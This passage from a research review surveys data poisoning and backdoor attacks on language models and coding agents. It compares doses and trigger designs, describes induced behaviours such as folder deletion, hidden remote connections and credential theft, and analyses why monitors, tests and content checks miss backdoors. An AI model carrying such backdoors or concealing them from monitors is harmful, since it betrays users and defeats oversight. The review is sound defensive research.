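| File path | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The poisoned prose was more effective than the poisoned conversations and also harder to detect, because it lacks the chat markers that a filter can search for. In earlier experiments, making poison look innocent had sometimes made it less effective. Wan and colleagues' correctly labeled examples, for instance, worked less well than mislabeled ones.

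The researchers did not run either form through a filter, however, so the difference in detectability is expected but untested. The prose is also vulnerable to detection because every document has to connect the same trigger with the same web address. A developer who looked for an unknown address recurring across thousands of unrelated pages might find it.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a response to imitate from poisoned conversations, but learns a belief from poisoned prose. Clean post-training consists largely of new conversations, which can overwrite the imitated response. This training doesn't contradict the belief, so the agent can still act on it in a chat format that wasn't in the poisoned data. The idea came from synthetic document fine-tuning.

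This explanation is largely untested. The researchers did not ask the finished agents about the rule or look for it in their internal activity, as Slocum and colleagues did with planted facts. One result also fits poorly with overwriting. With the file path, the largest model trained on sample conversations never produced the command when tested after pretraining, before clean post-training could have overwritten anything.

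The model may have learned the behavior but tied it to the chat formats in the poison, none of which matched the test format. A format mismatch doesn't always defeat an attack, since Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked despite one. Testing the pretrained model in one of the poison's formats would show whether it had learned to issue the command at all. Variety may also matter. The prose came in 50 styles and the conversations in 20, and varied documents helped in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

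### Smaller amounts of poison

The researchers tested lower poison rates in the largest model with prose and the rare string, using one run for each rate. Pass@32 fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, then rose to 1.4% at 0.0005%. The researchers attribute this rise to chance, since the last two figures represent only about 8 and 14 requests out of 1,000. The single-try success rates at those two poison rates were 0.04% and 0.07%. The model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so some trace of the backdoor survived at the lowest poison rate. The 20.0% comes from the best of the three runs at 0.1%, which makes the fall look steeper than it would from their average of 10.5%.

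In five other runs, 250 poisoned documents had no effect. The same number was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, but the documents in these five runs contained only about an eighth as much text.

Another run shows that a single result can establish little. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, including 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8% with the rare string. The best model of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens, with ten times as many poisoned documents, reached only 9.4%. The researchers did not test the largest model with the more dangerous trigger, the file path, at any dose between 250 documents and the full 0.1%, so the smallest dose that would work is unknown.

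### Easy for a user to miss, easy for software to match

Whether the command looks plausible depends on what the user asked for. Someone who asked the agent to set up a server might not question the command, because genuine installation guides often use similar ones. Someone who asked for a list of recently changed files would find it strange if they saw it. But an agent can run many commands during a task, and a user who checks only the result won't see them.

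Software can recognize the command much more easily because it is a fixed string. The researchers counted successes with a text search that allowed for small variations. But a company would not know the attacker's address in advance, so it would have to block every command that downloads and runs a script, including legitimate ones, or allow only approved addresses. Hu and colleagues recommend similar controls, such as isolating the agent and requiring a person to approve risky commands, but they did not test any.

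They also leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could induce behavior that has no fixed form, such as writing commands adapted to the computer an agent is running on or inserting a different weakness into each program it edits. Tran and colleagues taught models to write insecure functions for unfamiliar programs, but they used fine-tuning.

### Deleting files and opening a hidden connection

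Attackers who control later stages of training have already induced a wider range of actions. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied another case of model poisoning, in which an attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it for others to use in their coding agents. They used Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters that reason in writing before they act. The trigger was a made-up word that the agent came across in a file or file name while working.

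One of the three induced behaviors was conspicuous. The agent deleted everything in the user's working folder, which ended the task. In the other two, which were hidden, the agent carried on with the requested job but also either installed a program that sent the user's later commands to the attacker or opened a connection through which the attacker could control the computer.

The study therefore compares a conspicuous action with hidden ones under the same conditions, which few poisoning experiments do. The researchers combined about 2,400 clean examples with 600 or 1,200 poisoned ones, and added extra clean examples to prevent false alarms. They tested the models on five open-source projects that were not in the training data, with 20 runs per project. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in runs where the agent encountered the trigger.

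| Behavior | 4 billion parameters, 600 poisoned examples | 4 billion, 1,200 | 9 billion, 600 | 9 billion, 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the working folder | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Report the user's commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Open a remote connection | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

With 1,200 poisoned examples, the success rate for all three behaviors averaged about 89% across the two models. With 600, deletion was the easiest to induce in the smaller model and the hardest in the larger one. These results don't suggest that a conspicuous action is easier or harder to teach than a hidden one, at least when both are fixed commands. Success depended far more on the project than on the behavior. With 600 poisoned examples, it ranged from 0% to 30% on one project and from 60% to 100% on another.

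Longer commands may be slightly harder to teach. With 600 poisoned examples, the smaller model tried to install the reporting program in 41.3% of runs, but it sometimes garbled the command, so only 32.7% succeeded. It made no such errors with the other two behaviors.

When Syros and colleagues cut the number of poisoned examples to 240 or fewer, neither model installed the reporting program on the new projects, although the attack sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data. The researchers warn against comparing these amounts with Hu and colleagues' poison rates, because one study counts examples of whole coding sessions and the other counts pretraining tokens.

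### What gave the agents away

Syros and colleagues trained the models to acknowledge the trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it. When they left this acknowledgment out of the poisoned examples for the reporting program, the attack's success rate on new projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0.0% in the larger one. A person or program that read the reasoning could therefore have caught the attack, but a user who read just the agent's final reply might see only the result of the requested task.

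The researchers did not test a monitor, and the weakness may not be permanent. They cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless. In their own experiment, the larger model trained without the acknowledgment still carried out the attack in 60.9% of tests on tasks like those in its training data.

The agents rarely revealed the backdoor by misbehaving without the trigger. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, behavior and dose, they never did. In the remaining one, the larger model opened a remote connection in five of 20 clean runs on a single project.

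Benchmark scores were a weak sign of the backdoor. Fine-tuning on the poisoned data lowered the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 42.9% to 38.1%, partly because the agent ran out of time more often. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks then raised the score to 40.9%, while the attack's success rate stayed at about 95%. The larger model did not recover on this test. Its score was 54.3% before poisoning and 47.3% at the end of training. Someone who compared it with the original model could measure the loss but would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

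A safety test can also miss the backdoor if it runs the model in the wrong harness, the program that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. The poisoned examples came from Anthropic's Claude Code, where the trigger worked 97% and 91% of the time in the two models. In OpenAI's Codex, which expects commands in a different form, those rates fell to 37% and 63%. The researchers also made versions of the backdoor that depended on Claude Code offering a particular tool. The trigger then worked 62.8% and 95.0% of the time with that tool present, and never without it or in a third harness.

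Three of the Kerkoporta researchers also worked on *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of both poisoned datasets and poisoned models. Either can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code or act maliciously in other ways. An attacker who poisons a dataset doesn't need to persuade anyone to adopt a particular model, because developers who train on the data would create the backdoor themselves.

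Lazarus, another Microsoft attack, uses no poisoned data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it makes an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears, without any retraining. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that the attacker edits fewer than ten of the model's neurons, the small units that make up its layers, and that advanced AI agents can find the edits because they look abnormal. The same inspection may not work on a model trained on poisoned data, since training adjusts parameters throughout a model and would probably not leave a handful of neurons that stand out.

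## Why some behaviors are easier to teach than others

The studies of gibberish, false facts and malicious commands all report how much poison they used, and the table converts the main doses to tokens. Ranking the behaviors by dose may be misleading.

| Behavior | Poisoned tokens | Where the poison went | Clean training afterward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | Pretraining | None | Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size |
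| Gibberish after a trigger | 1 million | Pretraining | Fine-tuning and preference training | Clearly effective |
| Fixed command after a rare string | 500,000 | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | Appeared on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries |
| Fixed command after a rare string | 100 million | Pretraining | The same three steps | Appeared on 10.5% of prompts in 32 tries |
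| False fact, no trigger | 1 million to 5 million | Fine-tuning of a finished chatbot | None | Belief typically emerged in this range |

The false facts can't be ranked against the other behaviors by how easy they are to teach, because Slocum and colleagues planted them without a trigger in a finished 70-billion-parameter chatbot and tested it immediately afterward.

Gibberish and the command are easier to compare, because Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both pretrained on 100 billion tokens and then applied clean post-training. Gibberish worked with 1 million poisoned tokens. With 10 million, the command appeared on only 0.8% of prompts, even though the agent had 32 tries at each prompt. In these two setups, the command needed far more than ten times as many poisoned tokens.

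The behavior may not fully explain the difference, because the two teams also used different triggers and poison designs. The choice of trigger had a large effect on the command, which appeared on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path. The rare string's position in the prompt mattered much less. The command appeared on 10.5% of prompts when Hu and colleagues put the string inside a block of background text, and on 12.5% when they put it on its own at a random position.

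Later training can also change the ranking in either direction. Tuning on clean data weakened the product preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, especially in larger models. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch to German with three different mixtures of poison and clean data. All three worked almost every time at first, but the behavior faded at different speeds under clean training. One mixture's success rate fell faster than another's early on but ended up higher. How well a model has learned a behavior therefore doesn't predict how long it will last.

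Clean training can even strengthen a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, describes agents fine-tuned on poisoned data meant to make them consult a tool the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was only 0–0.2%. Clean reinforcement learning raised it to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on new ones. The attacker's tool gave correct answers, so agents that used it earned more reward. Hu and colleagues' command didn't help with tasks, and its success rate with the rare string fell from 13.1% after fine-tuning to 10.5% after reinforcement learning.

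Four factors could explain the differences in dose: how much the output has to depend on the prompt, how low a probability the model assigns to it, how much clean data contradicts it, and whether the model can produce it at all.

### Fixed and tailored outputs

Nonsense or a fixed command doesn't have to suit the prompt, but insecure code usually has to do what the developer asked and fit into their program. If this dependence on the prompt makes a behavior hard to teach, fixed outputs should require less poisoned data than tailored ones.

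In Li and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuned chat models, fixed refusals succeeded much more often than slanted opinions, which the models had to compose afresh. The results on code show a similar pattern. An early autocompleter learned to suggest one insecure encryption mode every time. Database weaknesses, which depend on how a program handles its input, were the least reliably induced in all the models that Tran and colleagues poisoned.

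Two results don't fit the pattern that behaviors are harder to teach when the correct output depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues taught models to repeat whatever private prompt they had received, so the correct output was different every time, and the behavior survived post-training. The German backdoor also requires a new continuation for every passage. But each behavior follows a simple rule and uses a skill the model had already learned from clean data, either copying text or writing German. Dependence on the prompt probably matters only when the model has to work out something new from it, such as where in a program a weakness would fit.

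The explanation also doesn't account for the gap between gibberish and the command, since neither depends on the prompt. Gibberish may be easier to teach because it leaves more room for error. The poisoned documents in Zhang and colleagues' study each contained different random characters, and almost any nonsense passes the perplexity test. A command has to be exact. If a model gets each token right 98% of the time, it produces a 30-token command without a mistake only 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55% of the time. Syros and colleagues' smaller agent did sometimes garble its longest command. Hu and colleagues counted only intact commands, so their results don't show how often their agents produced garbled ones.

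### Expectations and contrary evidence

Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to a false claim before training predicted how firmly it believed the claim afterward. That probability comes mostly from text the model had already learned from, so for false facts its effect is hard to tell apart from the effect of how much contrary evidence that text contains. For example, a model assigns a low probability to an inverse-cube law of gravity because thousands of texts state the correct law.

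Language models assign random tokens about as low a probability as any text can have, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach models to produce them after a trigger. A low initial probability therefore seems to matter much less when almost no clean text contradicts the poison, as with a rare trigger.

The following example illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Suppose a model chooses between the attacker's version and the normal one according to how often it has seen each. It has seen F planted examples and T clean examples that contradict them. Its initial expectations have the same weight as one example of the attacker's version and 50 of the normal one. Then

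log-odds = ln((F + 1) / (T + 50)).

Log-odds of zero mean that both versions are equally likely, and positive log-odds mean that the attacker's version is more likely. Before training, the log-odds are ln(1/50) ≈ −3.9, so the attacker's version has a probability of about 2%. The table shows the effect of planting 200 examples. Doubling the clean corpus also doubles the number of contrary examples.

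| Target | Contrary examples | Log-odds | Probability of the attacker's version | Probability with twice the clean corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output after a unique trigger | 0 | +1.4 | 80% | 80% |
| Obscure fact | 10 | +1.2 | 77% | 74% |
| Well-known fact | 10,000 | −3.9 | 2% | 1% |

The attacker needs 49 planted examples to make the two versions equally likely after the trigger, regardless of the size of the corpus. The well-known fact requires 10,049, or 20,049 if the corpus doubles. The outcome therefore depends on the number of poisoned examples when nothing in the corpus contradicts them, but it depends almost entirely on their share of the corpus when many examples do. An obscure fact behaves almost like a trigger because little in the corpus contradicts the poison.

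Several results fit this explanation. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the clean data almost never contained the backdoor triggers, and adding more of it made little difference to the backdoors. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, which had no trigger, the attack's success kept rising as the poisoned share of the data grew. Tran and colleagues' first attempt at a coding backdoor failed when many of the clean scripts were written in the style that served as the trigger.

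Graf and colleagues' product claims fit this explanation less well. Two models that received similar numbers of poisoned tokens shifted by similar amounts, although their poison rates differed tenfold. The rate should have mattered, because the web contains many opinions about Renault and Citroën. Perhaps genuine opinions about the two brands are so evenly balanced that a little poisoned data can change how a model compares them.

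The file path result is also hard to explain by contrary evidence. A company's name in a path is more likely to appear in ordinary text than a string of rare characters, so there should have been more contrary evidence for the path, but it worked much better as a trigger. Expectations may explain this, because the path appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a fairly normal response.

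A simple count also leaves out the order of the examples, although clean examples did far more to remove the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' Llama model when they came after the poison than when they were mixed with it. It also gives every example equal weight. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that which of two conflicting claims a model adopts depends partly on how often each appears and partly on how trustworthy its source looks. In their own tests, however, attributing a false claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none made little difference, which gives some support to weighting mentions equally.

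A direct test would plant the same number of false statements about many facts and vary how often the truth appears in the clean data. None of these experiments did that. Slocum and colleagues came closest by sorting facts into groups, but they estimated each fact's plausibility from the model's answers rather than counting how often the training data stated the truth.

### What the model can already do

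Some attacks may fail because the model can't perform the behavior they try to teach. Zhang and colleagues suggested this might be why 100 million poisoned tokens in pretraining did not make their models comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues needed only 100 examples to teach the same behavior to Llama, a finished chatbot.

This suggests that teaching a model a new skill differs from teaching it when to use one it already has, and that only the second can be done with little poisoned data. If so, larger models should be easier to poison with behaviors that require skill, but no easier to poison with gibberish, which requires none. The pretraining results largely fit this prediction. Model size hardly changed the number of documents needed for gibberish, but the prompt-repeating attack and Hu and colleagues' command both worked better in larger models.

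A model's ability only partly explains why some behaviors are easier to teach than others. Tran and colleagues poisoned a 32-billion-parameter coding model with a fixed trigger. It produced one weakness 95.2% of the time and another 2.3%, though it could surely write both. Aghakhani and colleagues' larger code model was slightly harder to poison than their smaller one. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, which takes no special skill to express, and their largest models kept less of it after clean tuning than their smallest.

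### When clean data creates a backdoor

Clean data can sometimes strengthen the poison, although the log-odds example assumes it never does. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a backdoor formed only after they added clean data.

In the main experiment, researchers instructed a "teacher" model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists. Earlier work had shown that such lists can pass on a teacher's traits, an effect called subliminal learning, but this copy still answered in English. The researchers repeated the training with the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This time the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and answered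 everyone else in English.

The extra training was not the cause. When the researchers trained the model on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, it never answered in German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time. When they kept the dataset at 30,000 lists, the German rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and was zero with all or none poisoned.

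The table shows how often the trait appeared with its trigger in this and three other experiments. Qwen3 has 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 has 4 billion.

| Trait | Model | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | Qwen3 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering in German | Gemma 3 | 0% | 98.7% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, after training on outdated bird names | Qwen3 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
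| Malicious answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | Qwen3 | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading a digit with a white patch as a 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The effect on malicious answers is smaller, but in that case the clean examples replaced poisoned ones instead of adding to them. The model trained on only a fifth as many poisoned examples gave malicious answers more often. An untrained model gave them 4.3% of the time, so training on poisoned examples alone had very little effect.

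Clarke and colleagues attribute the effect to an ambiguity in the poisoned examples. Each one contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and a trigger (the name Michael), so the model could learn to associate German with either. Training tends to favor the smallest change to the model that fits the data. Because the task takes up nearly the whole prompt and the name is one word, connecting German with number lists takes a smaller change than connecting it with the name. The connection with number lists has no effect when a user later asks for a short story. When the training data also includes clean number lists for other users, only the name predicts German.

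They express this as a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that penalizes large changes. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the teacher's trait that appears in response to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

Here q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the penalties for connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger, and c is much larger. For illustration, the researchers set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones,

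L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03.

With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015 and L rises to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

The formula matches several other results. The German answers disappeared when the researchers removed the names from the prompts or replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, although the general instructions slightly increased the malicious answers. With 100,000 clean lists, the model still needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn anything. The formula does not explain why Gemma learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, or why the effect vanished when the researchers trained it with a simpler optimizer.

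"Clean data" therefore includes two kinds of examples with opposite effects on a backdoor. Examples that show the trigger followed by a normal answer weaken it, as in Tran and colleagues' failed attempt. Examples of the same task without the trigger can strengthen it, because they rule out the possibility that the task alone calls for the behavior. Earlier studies had found that clean data could have little effect on poisoning, weaken it, or tie the behavior more closely to its trigger, but none had found that clean data was necessary. Models trained on the poison alone still learned the behavior. For example, four batches of pure poison taught Souly and colleagues' model to switch to German.

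The finding may have little effect on pretraining attacks. A web corpus contains so much trigger-free text that an attacker's poison would always have clean text to contrast with. Clarke and colleagues also found that extra clean data lowered success again once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example, and a few hundred poisoned documents in a web corpus would be spread far more thinly than that. They fine-tuned only small models and did not test pretraining. For fine-tuning, though, the finding means a developer can't show that a suspicious dataset is harmless by training a model on that dataset alone.

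### General damage and the poison rate

A backdoor is a targeted change, but poison can also make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how this general damage grows. They corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining tokens and compared each model with a clean one of the same design and training length. They measured damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, so a rise from 20 to 21 is 5% damage.

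They found that the damage roughly follows a power law,

damage ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poison rate and C is a constant. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

This was unexpected because the simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2. A well-trained model's parameters are near a minimum of its error, where any small change makes its predictions slightly worse. A little poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to the poison rate. Near a smooth minimum, error rises with the square of that distance, so doubling the poison rate quadruples the increase in error. Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent must be a whole number in this smooth setting.

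Their alternative starts from the observation that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. Suppose training limits how strongly any one example can affect the model. A stricter limit reduces the influence of each poisoned example but also loses some of what the rare examples teach. The best limit depends on the amount of poison, and this dependence produces fractional exponents.

In a simplified model that can be solved exactly, the exponent also depends on how much clean data there is for each thing the model has to learn. It is q/(q + 2) when data is scarce and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful, where a lower q means that extreme examples are more common. (This q is unrelated to the q in the regression.) For q = 2 the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison rate to a tenth would reduce the damage by a factor of about 3 with scarce data and 10 with plentiful data, compared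 with 100 in the smooth theory.

When data is scarce, a feature of the world may have only one or two clean examples, and a single poisoned example can outweigh them. Plentiful data dilutes the poison with many clean examples of every feature. Obscure facts differ from well-known ones in a similar way. If the same holds for language models, small amounts of random corruption do more harm than the smooth theory predicts, mainly on topics the model has rarely read about.

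The researchers have not established the assumptions needed to apply the simplified model to real language models. They suggest that stopping training after a finite time acts like the limit on each example's influence. They also used higher poison rates than studies of attacks do, and warn that the law may not hold at very low rates. Since they did not measure whether any attack succeeded, their exponents can't be used to estimate how much poison a backdoor or a false claim would need. Damage to a model's general quality can grow with the poison rate even if a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, because all clean text affects general quality but almost none of it affects how the model responds to a unique trigger.

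### Conspicuousness and simplicity

Gibberish and fixed refusals are easier to induce than slanted opinions, and they are also easier to notice. If that pattern held generally, users would catch the attacks that are easiest to carry out. But the conspicuous behaviors that researchers have studied most are also simple, and many of the plausible ones are complex, so simplicity may explain the difference instead. Anthropic described the backdoors in the 250-document study as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behavior. Sorting the cases by both conspicuousness and complexity helps show which property affects how easily a behavior is taught.

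| | Conspicuous | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Deleting the working folder: 84% and 94% in two agents | Opening a hidden connection: 90% and 89% in the same agents; wrong sentiment label: 96–99% |
| New output for every prompt | Complying with harmful requests: failed in pretraining, 96% in fine-tuning | Slanted opinions: 33–57% |

Among fixed outputs, the plausible behaviors were about as easy to teach as the conspicuous one. The folder and the hidden connection are the fairest comparison because Syros and colleagues used the same models and the same number of poisoned examples for both. Li and colleagues tested two plausible behaviors, fixed wrong labels and slanted opinions, on the same models. The wrong labels succeeded far more often, even allowing for the higher baseline. In these cases, simplicity predicts success better than conspicuousness does. The results for harmful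 compliance suggest that a conspicuous behavior can also be hard to teach if the model lacks the necessary skill.

For false facts, the tradeoff reverses, because more absurd claims take more poisoned data to teach. People and models both reject absurd claims largely because they have been exposed to the truth many times. An obscure falsehood is easier to plant and harder for a reader to notice. Reinforcement learning may also favor behaviors that go unnoticed, since an agent can secretly consult an attacker's tool and still earn its reward, but not if it deletes the files it is working on.

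Plausible behaviors do seem harder to teach when they must be tailored, such as inserting a different weakness into each program. Even then, the difficulty comes from the tailoring rather than the plausibility, and it should shrink as models become more capable. The evidence does not include a pretraining experiment that pairs a unique trigger with a single fixed falsehood and compares it with gibberish in the same models. If gibberish was easy to teach because it is simple, the falsehood should need a similar number of documents.

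## What monitoring catches and what it misses

A developer can look for poisoning in five places: the training data, the answers to tests before release, the answers users receive, the actions an agent is about to take, and the model's internal activity. The table shows what each kind of inspection can detect. Several entries are inferences, because nobody has tested every behavior in all five places.

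| Inspection | Gibberish | Refusal | False claim | Insecure code | Fixed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Often | If the same apology recurs | Rarely | Partly, with code analyzers | If someone searches for a recurring address |
| Tests before release | Only with the trigger | Only with the trigger | Only if a question covers the claim | Only with the trigger and an analyzer | Only with the trigger |
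| Answers in use | Yes | Yes, but the cause looks ordinary | Only against a reliable reference | Only weaknesses the analyzer covers | Often absent from the final reply |
| Actions before they run | Nothing to see | Nothing to see | Nothing to see | Only if the agent runs the code | Yes, if a rule covers it |
| Internal activity | Probably, as a fixed kind of output | Hard to separate from ordinary caution | The topic, after narrow fine-tuning | Weaker signals | Probably, but untested |

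### Training data

A rare trigger gives an attacker little protection when someone inspects the documents, because most poisoned documents contain both the trigger and the behavior. The inspector still has to recognize which documents are poisoned. Random characters are easy to spot, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web pages removed almost all planted gibberish but left about two-thirds of planted claims.

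Some developers have a language model judge each document. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda wrote in *GhostBusters* (November 2026) that such judges can work well when the behavior is obvious from the documents, but that detection becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. They cite an experiment in which a model learned unwanted traits, such as political censorship, from another model's answers even after researchers had removed the documents that obviously displayed those traits. Subtle poison can sometimes be detected, however. Rosser and colleagues identified the hidden trait in a test dataset with a method that did not need to know it in advance.

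Documents that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe backdoors that formed only after they added clean data. They point out that this shows a limit of any method that audits or filters a dataset in isolation.

Many people who need to check a model can examine only the model, not its training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender should assume the data is unavailable, because an outside auditor usually won't have it and an attacker inside the company could delete the poisoned samples after training.

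### Tests before release

Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and a developer tests the model on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases the tester sees normal answers, whether the attacker planted gibberish or insecure code. A conspicuous backdoor and a plausible one are equally hidden until the trigger appears. For a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the developer would need about 3 million prompts.

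The calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, but backdoors are often less precise. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested random pieces of a five-token trigger on several models. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half of the time, and one vertical bar, a character common in tables and code, could be enough. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a piece that worked, 10,000 random tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. Llama models with 8 billion parameters also responded often, especially to pieces of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches.

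Ordinary tests cannot trigger some backdoors. The agents in *SilentCall* behave correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year, then add a hidden call to outside software that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. Before that year, random prompts cannot reveal the backdoor unless the tester also changes the date. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that the backdoor activates in at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

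Careless poisoning can leave signs that don't depend on the trigger. In *SilentCall*, when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor behavior appeared even without the trigger, so an ordinary test could have found it. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and compared many of them with versions fine-tuned only on clean data. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by between about −7.5 and +10 points. The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak by ordinary methods.

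Those signs make a model look odd but don't reveal what the attacker planted. When Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of tokens from the models' vocabularies as possible triggers, they often found the real one, but many other tokens also made the models comply with harmful requests. Two methods that search step by step for an effective prompt found such tokens but never the planted trigger. A third, which measures how sharply a token disturbs the parameters responsible for refusing, found the trigger 42% of the time. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

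They also argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants, because a model contains many harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when told to. A search for any hidden rule would find all of them. Even knowing the behavior may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the bad behavior was known and searched for the situation that set it off, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

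An untriggered false claim can appear whenever someone asks about its subject. A tester can find it without guessing a secret phrase, but has to choose the right subject and know the right answer. The medical benchmarks in Alber and colleagues' study covered so much of medicine that false claims about a few topics left the scores almost unchanged.

### After the first firing

Conspicuous and plausible backdoors part once users start to set them off. Call each occasion on which the trigger produces the behavior a firing, and suppose that each one leads to discovery with probability d, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k firings pass unnoticed before the discovery is (1 − d)^k × d, and the average of k is

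(1 − d) / d.

If users notice nine in ten of a backdoor's firings, as might happen with gibberish, an average of about 0.1 firings go unnoticed before discovery. If they notice one in a hundred, an optimistic guess for a subtle weakness in code, the average is 99. For a service that receives a million prompts a day, one of which contains the trigger, discovery would take about a day in the first case and about 100 days in the second. In the second case, there is also a 10% chance that the backdoor will fire about 230 times without anyone noticing.

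Assuming that each firing has an independent chance of being detected is too optimistic for software checks. A static analyzer either has a rule for a weakness or doesn't, so seeing the same weakness again won't help. Suppose an analyzer always catches half of the weaknesses an attacker might plant, and developers notice one firing in a hundred of the rest. Half of the attacks would be caught the first time they fire, and the other half would fire unnoticed 99 times on average, so the overall average would be about 50 unnoticed firings. If each firing instead had an independent 50% chance of detection, which is roughly the average here, the expected number would be only one.

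Detection also depends on who sees the output. In Zhang and colleagues' prompt-repeating attack, the attacker may be the only person who sees it, and has no reason to complain. When one program passes text to another, gibberish can go unread.

Software can help detect behaviors with a recognizable form. A perplexity monitor can flag nonsense, and a text search can count refusals. *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (2025) describes a method that varies the prompt given to a coding model and looks for malicious strings that stay in the output. This works well for a model that always inserts the same line, but not for one that writes the weakness differently in each program, because there is no constant string to find.

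### Why a good content check can fail in use

Detecting false claims and insecure code requires checking the content itself. Harmful answers are usually much rarer in use than in the studies that test such checks, so a flagged answer is less likely to be harmful in use. As an invented example, suppose a check flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, both in a study and in use. If half of the answers in the study are harmful, about 95% of the flagged answers there are harmful. If one in 1,000 answers in use is harmful, only about 2% of the flagged answers are.

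| | In the study | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful answers | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 450 | 900 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 25 | 49,950 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 1.8% |

The check is equally good in both columns. For even half of its flags to be correct in use, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.09%. Alber and colleagues' knowledge-graph check flagged more than half of the harmless passages in its test. Under the same assumptions, about one in 600 of its flags would be correct.

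False alarms also lower the chance of discovery. Suppose the million answers arrive in one day and the company's reviewers can read 500 of the 50,850 flagged ones, chosen at random. The chance that the check flags a given harmful answer and a reviewer then reads it is

0.9 × 500 / 50,850 ≈ 0.9%.

A check that catches nine harmful answers in ten therefore gives d ≈ 0.01, even if the reviewers make no mistakes. On average, about 110 harmful answers would pass before anyone read one.

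A check for gibberish avoids most of this trouble because clean models almost never produce any. If a perplexity monitor wrongly flagged one normal answer in 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms a day at the same service, and one person could review them all. A backdoor that fired once a day would still be discovered quickly. Conspicuous behavior is therefore easier for defenders to catch, because users notice it unaided and software can recognize it with few false alarms.

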